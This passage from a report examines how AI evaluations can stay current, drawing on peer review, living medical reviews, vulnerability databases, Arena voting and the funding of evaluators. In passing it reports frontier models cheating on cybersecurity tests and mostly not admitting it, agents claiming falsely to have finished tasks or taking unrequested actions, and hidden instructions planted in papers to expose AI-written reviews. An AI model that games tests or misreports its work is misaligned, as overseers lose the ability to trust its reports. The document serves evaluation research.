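The hint about citations seemed to make people more willing. Among those who opened the email, 45% agreed when sent the plainest version and about 51% when sent the hint, though the increase is somewhat uncertain after the working paper's correction for testing several effects at once. Promising more readers made no clear difference. More importantly, the published version of the study (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant effect of any variation on what the economists contributed. The agreement rate would therefore have been misleading, as the easiest result to count also was for Airbnb's coupon.

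The fit between the article and the economist seems to have mattered more. Economists wrote longer and better comments when the article's text was closer to their own research. Those with a higher reputation were more likely to decline, but those who took part tended to write longer and better comments. Chen and colleagues didn't assign the quality of the match at random, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between emails. It still suggests that organisers of AI evaluations should work hard to find the right specialist for each test.

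The experiment left Wikipedia's ordinary editors to maintain the articles. By December 2019, three years after it ended, they had incorporated only 114 of the 1,097 posted comments (10.4%). Some of the other comments may not have called for any change, and Chen and colleagues found that editors were more likely to use the better ones. But much of the experts' advice probably went to waste because nobody had the job of acting on it. Nobody asked the economists to come back a year later, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have.

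### Medical reviews that are supposed to stay current

A systematic review gathers all the studies that bear on a medical question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and usually combines their results. New trials can make it out of date. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews to see when new evidence justified an update, such as a new harm or a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect. Half of the reviews lasted 5.5 years or more before such evidence appeared, but 23% lasted less than two years, and 7% were already out of date when they were published.

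This is slow compared with AI. At DeepSeek's pace, "deepseek-chat" would go through more than 30 versions in 5.5 years.

Many authors don't update their reviews even at this slower pace. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, relies heavily on unpaid authors. According to *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, only 43% of the 682 reviews that Cochrane published in 2010 had been updated with a new search by June 2017. The missing updates may not have mattered much, because only eight of 204 updated reviews that combined trial results for a main outcome reached a different conclusion. But readers can't tell which reviews' conclusions will change until someone updates them.

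In 2014, researchers proposed "living" systematic reviews, whose authors keep searching for new studies and add them as they appear. Millard, Synnot and colleagues followed six early ones in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (2019). Two to four authors maintained each review, and five of the six had some money for staff. The authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on each review, depending on how many new papers they had to check and whether they were republishing it. They were enthusiastic, but worried about how to keep going in the long term.

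Covid-19 was a much harder test. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined all 25 living reviews of the disease that Cochrane had published by June 2023:

| Updates since first publication | Reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| One | 8 |
| Two or more | 4 |

Six of the reviews had promised updates every four to six months, but only one kept to its schedule. De Silva and colleagues could check 16 of the reviews against a full list of relevant trials. Those 16 had dealt with 118 trials and were missing another 119.

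Some of this was due to delays at Cochrane, not to the authors. Of the missing trials, 49 were published before the latest version of the review came out, nearly all while it was waiting with Cochrane's editors. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months. After it reorganised its editorial process, it published none of the 13 later submissions that quickly. One author complained that a review was up to date when the team finished it but out of date again by the time it was published.

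The authors also lost interest or money. De Silva and colleagues interviewed six who had worked on 14 of the reviews between them. As the pandemic eased, their ordinary jobs took up more of their time, which was especially hard on those who also treated patients. Some lost their funding. One team gave up because new studies kept repeating the same weak research, so each update took work but taught readers nothing new.

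Most of the authors thought their conclusions were still correct even though their searches were old. They may well have been right, but one of them said "there is no way to show that", because Cochrane's website had no simple way to tell readers that a review didn't need updating. Only one team let readers see the new studies it had found since publication, using a public spreadsheet.

Living reviews from publishers other than Cochrane also fall out of date. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) covers 76 living reviews from various publishers. Of the 19 that had a planned schedule and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times the planned interval without a new version. None of the 76 carried a notice that its authors had stopped maintaining it. Of the 76, 62% named a source of funding, so having some money at the start doesn't guarantee upkeep.

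Some living reviews last. A Cochrane review of whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking went through 30 monthly searches and three full updates, according to *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024). The charity Cancer Research UK funded the review, and a core team of three met every week. Software ran most of the searches at the start of each month, and the team checked the results within a week. They posted their findings every month but rewrote the full review only if new evidence could change its conclusions or how certain those conclusions were.

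The Pan American Health Organization, a public body, did even more. Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026) report in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* that its review of Covid treatments grew from 44 studies to 924 trials over 48 updates. They also report that AI can now do much of the searching and checking. But of 34 automated tools in one survey, only one helped with publishing the update, the stage where many of Cochrane's reviews stalled.

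### The backlog of software flaws

When someone finds a security flaw in software, it usually gets an entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Hundreds of organisations, many of them software companies, write these entries without pay from the CVE programme. The companies have a private reason to help, since writing entries gives them some control over how the public learns about flaws in their products. The US government funds the programme's central administration.

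A company deciding what to fix first often needs more than a basic entry. So analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, have traditionally added a severity score and a list of the affected products in a second database, the National Vulnerability Database. Unlike the other experts in this section, these analysts are paid.

In February 2024 NIST suddenly stopped analysing most new entries in its database of software flaws. The security company VulnCheck found that about 93% of the entries added over the next three months had no analysis. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies, and it hired a contractor to help. By March 2025 its analysts were working about as fast as before the slowdown, but the number of new entries had risen by 32% in 2024, so the backlog kept growing.

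NIST then sped up, and says it analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. This still wasn't enough, and in April 2026 it gave up on analysing everything. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are already exploiting and flaws in software that the federal government uses or considers critical. Other flaws still get an entry, but NIST doesn't plan to analyse them unless someone asks.

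The number of new flaws has kept rising since, and the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Even at its record pace of 2025, NIST could have analysed fewer than half of them. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for a time when AI helps to find flaws (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the entries themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

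Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, thinks vulnerability databases struggle mainly because analysis takes time, which makes team size crucial, and because the work never ends and keeps growing. Anyone who tried to keep evaluations of every AI model current would face the same problems, so a fixed budget that was generous in the first year could be far too small by the third.

### Compulsory reviewing at computer science conferences

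Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which send each paper to several reviewers, as journals do. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had 21,575 papers to review in 2025 and used 20,518 reviewers. If each paper got four reviews, the average reviewer wrote about four within a few weeks.

Volunteers alone can't easily keep up with the growth in submissions, so several conferences now require authors to review papers as a condition of submitting their own. The big advantage over asking for volunteers is that the supply of reviewers grows with the number of papers. If every paper needs four reviews and each reviewer can write five, the conference needs 0.8 reviewers per paper, whether it gets a thousand papers or twenty thousand.

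But requiring people to review doesn't ensure that they review well. In 2025 the organisers of CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers that they would otherwise have accepted, because an author of each had been a "highly irresponsible" reviewer. Some of these reviewers had abandoned the job, and others had submitted extremely poor reviews, including some written by AI.

AI has made it much easier to hand in something that looks like a review. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. The organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in the papers that would make an AI model put telltale phrases in its review. They caught about 500 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI in this way, and rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

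None of these conferences compared compulsory reviewers with volunteers, so it isn't clear whether compulsory reviewers are worse, or by how much. Volunteers can also paste a paper into a chatbot. But the incentive is worrying, because someone who reviews only to get their own paper considered gains nothing from a careful review unless the organisers check it, and checking tens of thousands of reviews is a large job. Paying an evaluator a flat fee creates the same problem. The organisers look for cheats and punish the ones they find, which is close to the spot checks that Gao and colleagues recommend.

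Conference reviewers don't keep papers up to date either. Once the conference is over, nobody has to check whether a paper's results still hold for newer AI models.

### Comparing the fields

| Field | Cost per task | Private reward | Who assigns the task | Did maintenance last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal refereeing | Several hours | Standing with editors; $100 in one experiment | The editor | Yes for revisions, until the journal decides; none after publication |
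| Expert comments on Wikipedia | 10 to 20 minutes for a few articles | Possible citations and public thanks | The researchers, by email | Not tested for the experts; editors used about a tenth of the comments |
| Living medical reviews | Five minutes to 32 hours a month | Publications and recognition; sometimes funding | Mostly the authors themselves | Usually not; a few well-organised and funded teams kept going |
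| National Vulnerability Database | Paid analysts' time on each entry | Salary | NIST | Only for priority flaws since April 2026 |
| Conference reviewing | Several hours per paper, for several papers | The right to submit one's own paper | The organisers | Supply keeps up with new papers; nobody updates old reviews |

Experts in all of these fields were willing to start work. Unpaid work continued reliably in refereeing and conference reviewing, where an editor or organiser gives each person a specific task with a deadline. But this work produces first reviews rather than updates to earlier ones. Keeping an AI evaluation current is most like maintaining a living review, because the same people have to return to the same report, and most living review teams fell behind.

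The fields differ in too many ways to show that assigning the work explains the different outcomes. Refereeing also takes less work than maintaining a living review, and academics' careers depend on journals and conferences. Still, the e-cigarette team did for itself roughly what an editor does for referees. It split the work into monthly tasks, set deadlines and met weekly to make sure that someone did each task.

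AI evaluators would have a harder job than any of these volunteers. The busiest month for any of the pilot living reviews took its authors 32 hours, while the red-teaming refresh in the earlier example would take 400 hours each time. A red team may also have to negotiate access to each new version before it can begin, whereas medical reviewers can read a new trial once published, without the drug company's permission.

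## What has happened where volunteers already rate AI systems?

The largest volunteer effort in AI evaluation takes volunteers a few seconds at a time, while refereeing a paper or maintaining a medical review takes hours. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, lets people use AI models for free and choose which of two answers they prefer. Other volunteers share test results in a common archive or look for flaws in AI systems, which takes more work and can carry legal risk.

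### A vote that costs almost nothing

A visitor to Arena types a question, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer or calls it a tie, and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, so voters cannot easily favour a particular company.

An Arena voter usually wanted the answer anyway, so voting takes almost no extra effort, much like reviewing an Airbnb flat after staying there. Voters also benefit privately from early access to unreleased models, which developers test on Arena under codenames. This should appeal to what Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls a large community of model enthusiasts.

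Voters don't pay to run the models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presented the site, lists sponsors including Google, whose models Arena ranks.

Volunteers have kept contributing. Arena announced that it had passed 3 million votes in April 2025 and 82 million in June 2026. If both figures count the same kinds of vote, people cast about 185,000 a day between those dates. At that rate, a model that appeared in one contest in a hundred would collect 1,000 votes in about half a day. In practice it would take longer, because Arena splits the votes among separate rankings for text, images, video and so on.

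By June 2026 Arena had also hosted 700 million conversations, more than eight for every vote. Some of its modes don't ask for a vote, and in the others many users presumably take the answers and leave without voting. This free riding does little harm when so many other people vote.

### How votes become scores

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If models X and Y have strengths *x* and *y*, then

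P(X beats Y) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*x* − *y*))).

*3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people vote on computer games built by AI, uses the same formula and counts a tie as half a win for each side. If X and Y meet 1,000 times and X gets 640 wins, including half-wins from ties, the estimated difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 640/360, or about 0.58. Arena reports strengths on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so X would be rated 100 points above Y.

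The formula can also estimate how often one model would beat another when the two have never been compared directly. If Y beats a third model, Z, 60% of the time, its odds of beating Z are 1.5 to 1. X's odds of beating Y are 1.78 to 1, so its odds of beating Z should be 1.78 × 1.5, or 2.67 to 1. That means X should win 73% of the time. This estimate could be wrong if, for example, Z is unusually good at the kind of question that X answers badly.

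With hundreds of models, a computer looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers models that can interpret images, describes this calculation as a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate probabilities from yes-or-no results.

### Current scores, but for a narrow question

Arena is less likely than a fixed benchmark to become saturated. Its voters keep asking new questions, and strong models are compared with other strong models, so their scores can't get stuck at 100%. But the votes would become uninformative if voters could no longer tell a good answer from a very good one.

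Arena's rules, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the rankings. They also treat two dated versions of GPT-4o as separate models, so new versions don't inherit the votes of old ones. This is like Apple's rating reset, except that a popular new model can rebuild its score within days, and developers have no reason to delay an update to protect an old score.

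The rules also require a developer to confirm in writing that a model ranked before its public release is identical to the one it will release. They don't cover later changes to the model under the same name. Votes on the old version would then count alongside votes on the new one, as in an app store that never resets its ratings.

Arena is less helpful to people who still use an older model. It stops showing some models to voters, for example when a newer one in the same series exists. A retired model's score is then based on old votes, which compared it with the other models of its time on the questions people were asking then. Arena therefore keeps its results current mainly by ranking new models, and scores can still go out of date for older models that companies have built into their software.

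A bigger limitation for safety is that a vote records only which answer someone liked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that rankings built from these votes measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users asking typical questions. If someone asks how to grow a dangerous virus, and one model explains while the other refuses, that person will probably vote for the explanation, and most people couldn't tell whether it was correct.

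Votes are also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the behaviour won't appear in its first 1,000 votes. Having ten million monthly users doesn't solve this, because few of them are trying to provoke the behaviour and a vote gives them no way to report it.

### Rating agents without votes

Arena now also ranks agents, using evidence from people's ordinary work. Arena says it randomly assigns a model to each session and compares the results. The first version of the ranking combined five signals, including whether users praised the result or complained, whether the agent accepted corrections, and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist. Arena updated the signals in November 2026. In one week, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks.

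Most of these signals don't require a click, so they take even less effort from users than voting. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, which it doesn't describe doing for votes. It says this is because the mix of data shifts as new models arrive, but the same weighting would also help if a model changed while keeping its name.

Volunteer ratings can detect some behaviour that matters for safety. In October 2026 Arena added an alignment ranking. According to 杨 (2026), in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, it covers unrequested actions, facts or statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. An agent can do all of these while helping someone with a spreadsheet, so ordinary users will come across them. Users are much less likely to come across a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, which is the kind of ability specialist evaluators test.

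### Picking the best score

Plentiful volunteer votes don't help readers much if developers can choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million Arena contests covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model at once and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and no academic lab had any.

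The group included staff at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The group disclosed this and said it began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

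LMArena, as the company was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within the margin of error and so were not evidence of a real difference. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that error.

The more important disagreement is over the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, and one passage of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

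A rough check using the experiment with identical copies suggests LMArena is probably right that luck adds little to a model's apparent strength. The margins of error in that experiment were about 20 points either way, which implies a typical error of about 10 points. With errors of that size, the best of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning 53% of the time instead of 50%. But models at similar levels are so close together that a few points can move one past several rivals in the rankings, which are what headlines report.

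LMArena also pointed out that the error from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a score is 15 points too high after 1,000 votes and the model then gets 2,000 new ones, the combined score should be only about 5 points too high.

Fresh votes can't correct for a developer choosing a version that suits Arena's voters particularly well. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, but that depends on whether the version voters prefer is also better at other work.

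Indirect evidence suggests that a developer can get better at Arena-style questions without getting much better in general. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena correctly notes that this doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

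Developers get some of that data from Arena's volunteers. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together accounted for 29.7%. The ranking is a public good, but some of the volunteers' data is most useful to a few large companies.

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes, and Arena has adopted some of them:

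| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions | Developers see the results of private tests and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time | Developers may test several, if Arena has room |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such requirement |
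| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The last change fixes a problem that Singh and colleagues documented. They found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names.

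Arena also now labels a score "preliminary" if its votes came from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. This rule is stricter than LMArena's original plan, which would have applied the label only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. Since November 2025, Arena has shown the range of ranks that a model could plausibly hold. That range would have shown readers that the two identical copies might be equally good.

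These changes make the published scores more trustworthy, but readers still can't see the scores that developers chose not to publish.

### When volunteers' votes become a business

Arena became a company in spring 2025 and began selling evaluations that September. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the company's annualized revenue had reached $100 million. In October it raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation from investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

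At the voting rate above, that revenue comes to about $1.50 per vote. The experiments on paying reviewers suggested that money might displace goodwill, and volunteers might also resent a company that profits from their work. The number of votes shows no sign of either effect, since it grew enormously after Arena became a company. Voters get free use of expensive models in return, so many may never have thought of voting as a favour.

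Arena's customers include developers whose models it ranks, so it could come under pressure to please them. But it can't easily change a particular result in their favor, because voters don't know which models they are judging, and Arena has published its scoring software and some of its data. It has more discretion over the rules, such as how many private versions a developer may test. The dispute with Singh and colleagues was mostly about those rules, and began before Arena sold evaluations.

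### Sharing results that already exist

Arena runs the contests itself, while other projects collect scores from tests that somebody has already run, which saves readers from searching through papers and company blogs. Two of the best known closed in 2025. Papers with Code, which Meta hosted, gathered results from research papers. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ran downloadable models through a standard set of tests. Both depended on a company to host them, so volunteers couldn't keep either going on their own.

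*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for test results and a public archive that aims to collect them in one place. By 4 May 2026, the archive had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues drew on it for their audit of how rarely evaluators repeat each other's tests.

Contributors can submit results, write software that converts other formats, or suggest improvements to the format. Those who contribute significantly can become co-authors of the project's paper, which has 48 authors. Co-authorship is valuable to academics and, unlike a $25 coupon, costs the project almost nothing.

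The results came from just over a hundred contributions, averaging roughly 2,000 results each. People can submit that many because converters automatically turn existing files into the shared format. The archive is therefore evidence that volunteers will share results when sharing is easy, but it provides little evidence of whether they will run new tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in the archive would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

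Contributions also concentrate on models that get commercial attention. Excluding human baselines, five companies made 23 of the 24 systems that appear most often. Someone would probably have tested these models anyway, but the archive also includes thousands of less popular ones.

Once the project accepts a record into the archive, nobody can edit or replace it. Contributors deal with mistakes by adding a correction or retraction. If two people test the same model and get different results, the archive keeps both. This is a reasonable rule for an archive, because the older result may be right or the two tests may have measured different things. For example, the early model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge test with one harness and 48.8 with another.

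Keeping the details of old results also lets people find mistakes in them. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the official run of a model called Pythia had recorded empty answers and scored them as zero. In the new run, Pythia gave answers but still scored badly. On another benchmark, the two runs had the same setup but used different questions because the software had put the data in a different order.

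But someone choosing a model needs to know which result is current, and often can't find that out from the archive. In 98% of its results, the contributor either omitted the service that ran the model or marked it as unknown, and the service can affect how the model behaves.

### Looking for flaws, and the risk of being punished for it

Volunteers who look for dangerous flaws take on the most work and risk. They need skill and patience, and often have to break a developer's rules to find out whether its safeguards work. To the developer, a tester who tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon looks much like someone who wants to make one.

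*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, asks developers to make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith and report their findings responsibly. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from being sued, and a technical one from losing their accounts. Both build on the protection many software companies already give people who report security flaws.

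Protection from lawsuits and protection from losing access are separate promises, and a tester who has only the first can still lose their account in the middle of a project. For anyone trying to keep an evaluation current, losing the account may be worse than being sued, because it also prevents them from testing the next version.

The proposal also depends on who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered some protection but reserved that decision for themselves. Longpre and co-authors object because a company could withdraw the protection when a report embarrassed it. Developers are also reasonably concerned that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. An independent referee could weigh the evidence on both sides, though someone would have to pay the referee.

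Legal protection reduces the legal risk of testing but adds no reward, so it should do more to encourage individuals to run tests that take little time or money than to encourage expert red-teaming.

Companies can also offer a bug bounty, which is a payment for reporting a flaw. Suppose a company offers $10,000 for a serious flaw, and a skilled tester has a 5% chance of finding one first after 40 hours of work. The expected payment is $500, or $12.50 an hour. That is far below what specialists usually charge, though people who enjoy looking for flaws or have an unusually good chance of finding one may still take part.

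A bounty that pays only for flaws that still work does help keep information current, because testers have to use the current version and each update gives them a reason to look again. Their reports can show that an old evaluation is wrong. But nobody gets paid for trying 500 attacks and finding that they all fail, so when no reports come in, readers can't tell whether the system is safe or nobody has tried very hard. A lack of reports therefore doesn't confirm that the old evaluation is still right.

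## Who can be paid or obliged to keep evaluations current?

A salary or fixed fee can pay for work that bug bounties leave unpaid, such as trying attacks that fail. The money could come from the developer, users of its models, philanthropists or the state. A government can also oblige developers to update their own reports, and some laws are now intended to do this.

### When the developer pays

The developer is the obvious candidate because it has the money, controls access, and knows about changes before anyone else. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. It also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

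An evaluator that depends on one customer has a reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and co-authors, notes that auditing rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Anthropic's fee is probably a far smaller share of Accenture's income, because Accenture is so large. But a small evaluator whose only customers were three AI developers paying equal fees would get 33% of its income from each. Brundage and co-authors accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, because there are so few frontier developers.

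Credit ratings are a warning about this arrangement. A company that sells bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates how safe they are. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other, and their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

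The second study examined one agency's ratings of CDOs, the bundles of debt that did great damage in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's surveillance team, which monitors existing ratings, was more accurate than its more commercial ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. An agency can therefore publish a generous rating even when some of its staff have a more accurate view. This suggests that the people who update an AI evaluation report shouldn't also have to win the next contract.

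### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a fix in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and most hired and paid a private firm to do it. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

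The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years, while the others kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again, typically about ten days later |
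| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

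About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment can't show which changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. The changes probably work best together. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe whichever auditor it gets. Even when colleges check the readings, a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor business if plants choose whom to hire. The researchers also raised the money for the pool, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would willingly pay for honest audits of itself.

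Even so, this is much better evidence for spot checks than the classroom grading that Gao and colleagues drew on, because these auditors were professionals whose customers wanted a particular answer.

### Could AI evaluators use a pool?

In an AI version, developers would pay into a pool, and an independent body would assign evaluators and pay them from it. Suppose ten developers each have one flagship model that changes six times a year, and every change requires the $60,000 red-teaming refresh from the earlier example. The pool would need $3.6 million a year, plus about $720,000 to repeat a fifth of the work as a check. The refreshes would take 24,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about 13 specialists.

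That seems affordable. Brundage and co-authors estimate that a few hundred people already work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. But the pool in this example would cover only red-teaming, and a single laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices could use much of its budget.

Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI evaluations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they measured the same pollutants by standard methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments of frontier models, and that those organisations often design their research differently. If only two teams can test a model for biological risks, choosing between them at random changes little.

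Checking the results of AI evaluations could be easier than checking pollution audits in Gujarat. Pollution varies from day to day, so a college that repeated an honest auditor's measurement ten days later could get a different reading. A second evaluator can test the same snapshot of an AI model for as long as the developer keeps it available.

### When users or donors pay

People who rely on a model have more reason than its developer to want an accurate report. Investors pay some rating agencies, which shows that readers can fund reports, but reader-funded audits of frontier AI are still mostly a proposal. Brundage and co-authors suggest that businesses in high-stakes or regulated industries could pay for them.

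The difficulty is free riding. In the earlier example, 500 companies would each gain $2,000 from a test that costs $200,000. They could cover the cost by paying $400 each, but a company that refused to pay could still read the published report. The evaluator could show the results only to subscribers, but then the public would lose access to them.

Insurers may be a more promising version of the same idea. A company that insures businesses against losses caused by AI loses money if it underestimates the risk. It could charge more when the evaluation of a customer's AI system is out of date, which would give the customer a reason to pay to update it. Brundage and co-authors think insurers' incentives make them well suited to pay for audits. However, they found little evidence on how any alternative to payment by the developer works in practice, and they don't recommend a particular one.

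METR relies on money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that in October 2026 six METR staff began receiving company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. It can't veto METR's reports, though it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information.

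Having evaluators work inside a company could make updating much easier. METR had only three weeks to test GPT-5, but a team inside a company can learn about changes as staff plan them and doesn't have to negotiate access to each new version.

Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Donations can replace a developer's money, but the evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill. Donations can also stop, as funding did for some of the living medical reviews. METR is also small, with an estimated 21 to 50 staff in January 2026.

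### When the state pays

The UK AI Security Institute is much larger than METR, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In 2026 it tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. A developer might not have paid for that test, let alone published the result.

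According to Brundage and co-authors, governments seldom publish the results of their evaluations and often concentrate on risks that match national priorities. The British institute publishes more than most.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has substantially fewer resources. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, the newest being V3.1. DeepSeek had moved its API to a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the day before. CAISI belongs to NIST, which no longer tries to analyse every new software flaw, so state funding may not grow as fast as the work does.

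Even a well-funded institute has to choose between retesting an old model and testing a new one. The UK AI Security Institute says independent evaluations capture a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities at one moment. Paying for one evaluation doesn't commit a government to paying for the next.

### A company that pays for its own tests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety test results at its own expense. It launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It says it tests each new release and publishes every result, and it keeps a change log. It keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

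The tracker is current for new models. By 2 December it had 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, when both models were about two weeks old. Coverage of older models is less even. Gray Swan had run its tests of chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models, but its test of cheating by agents on only 20. Testing each new release also doesn't show whether an older model has changed since it was tested.

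Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some of the companies it ranks. It keeps editorial control of the public results and has a published conflict-of-interest policy, according to IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026). The chip company NVIDIA, which also makes AI models, helped develop 12 of the benchmarks. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November red-teaming contest. Attackers succeeded on 11.4% of attempts against it, compared with 0.3% against the most resistant model.

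Those contests are a cheap source of repeated red-teaming. In 12 days in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards, and about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Gray Swan has paid just over $1 million in prizes since September 2024 and tested 147 models in its contests, or about $7,000 in prizes per model. That figure excludes staff and computing, but it is far below the $60,000 assumed for a refresh by specialists.

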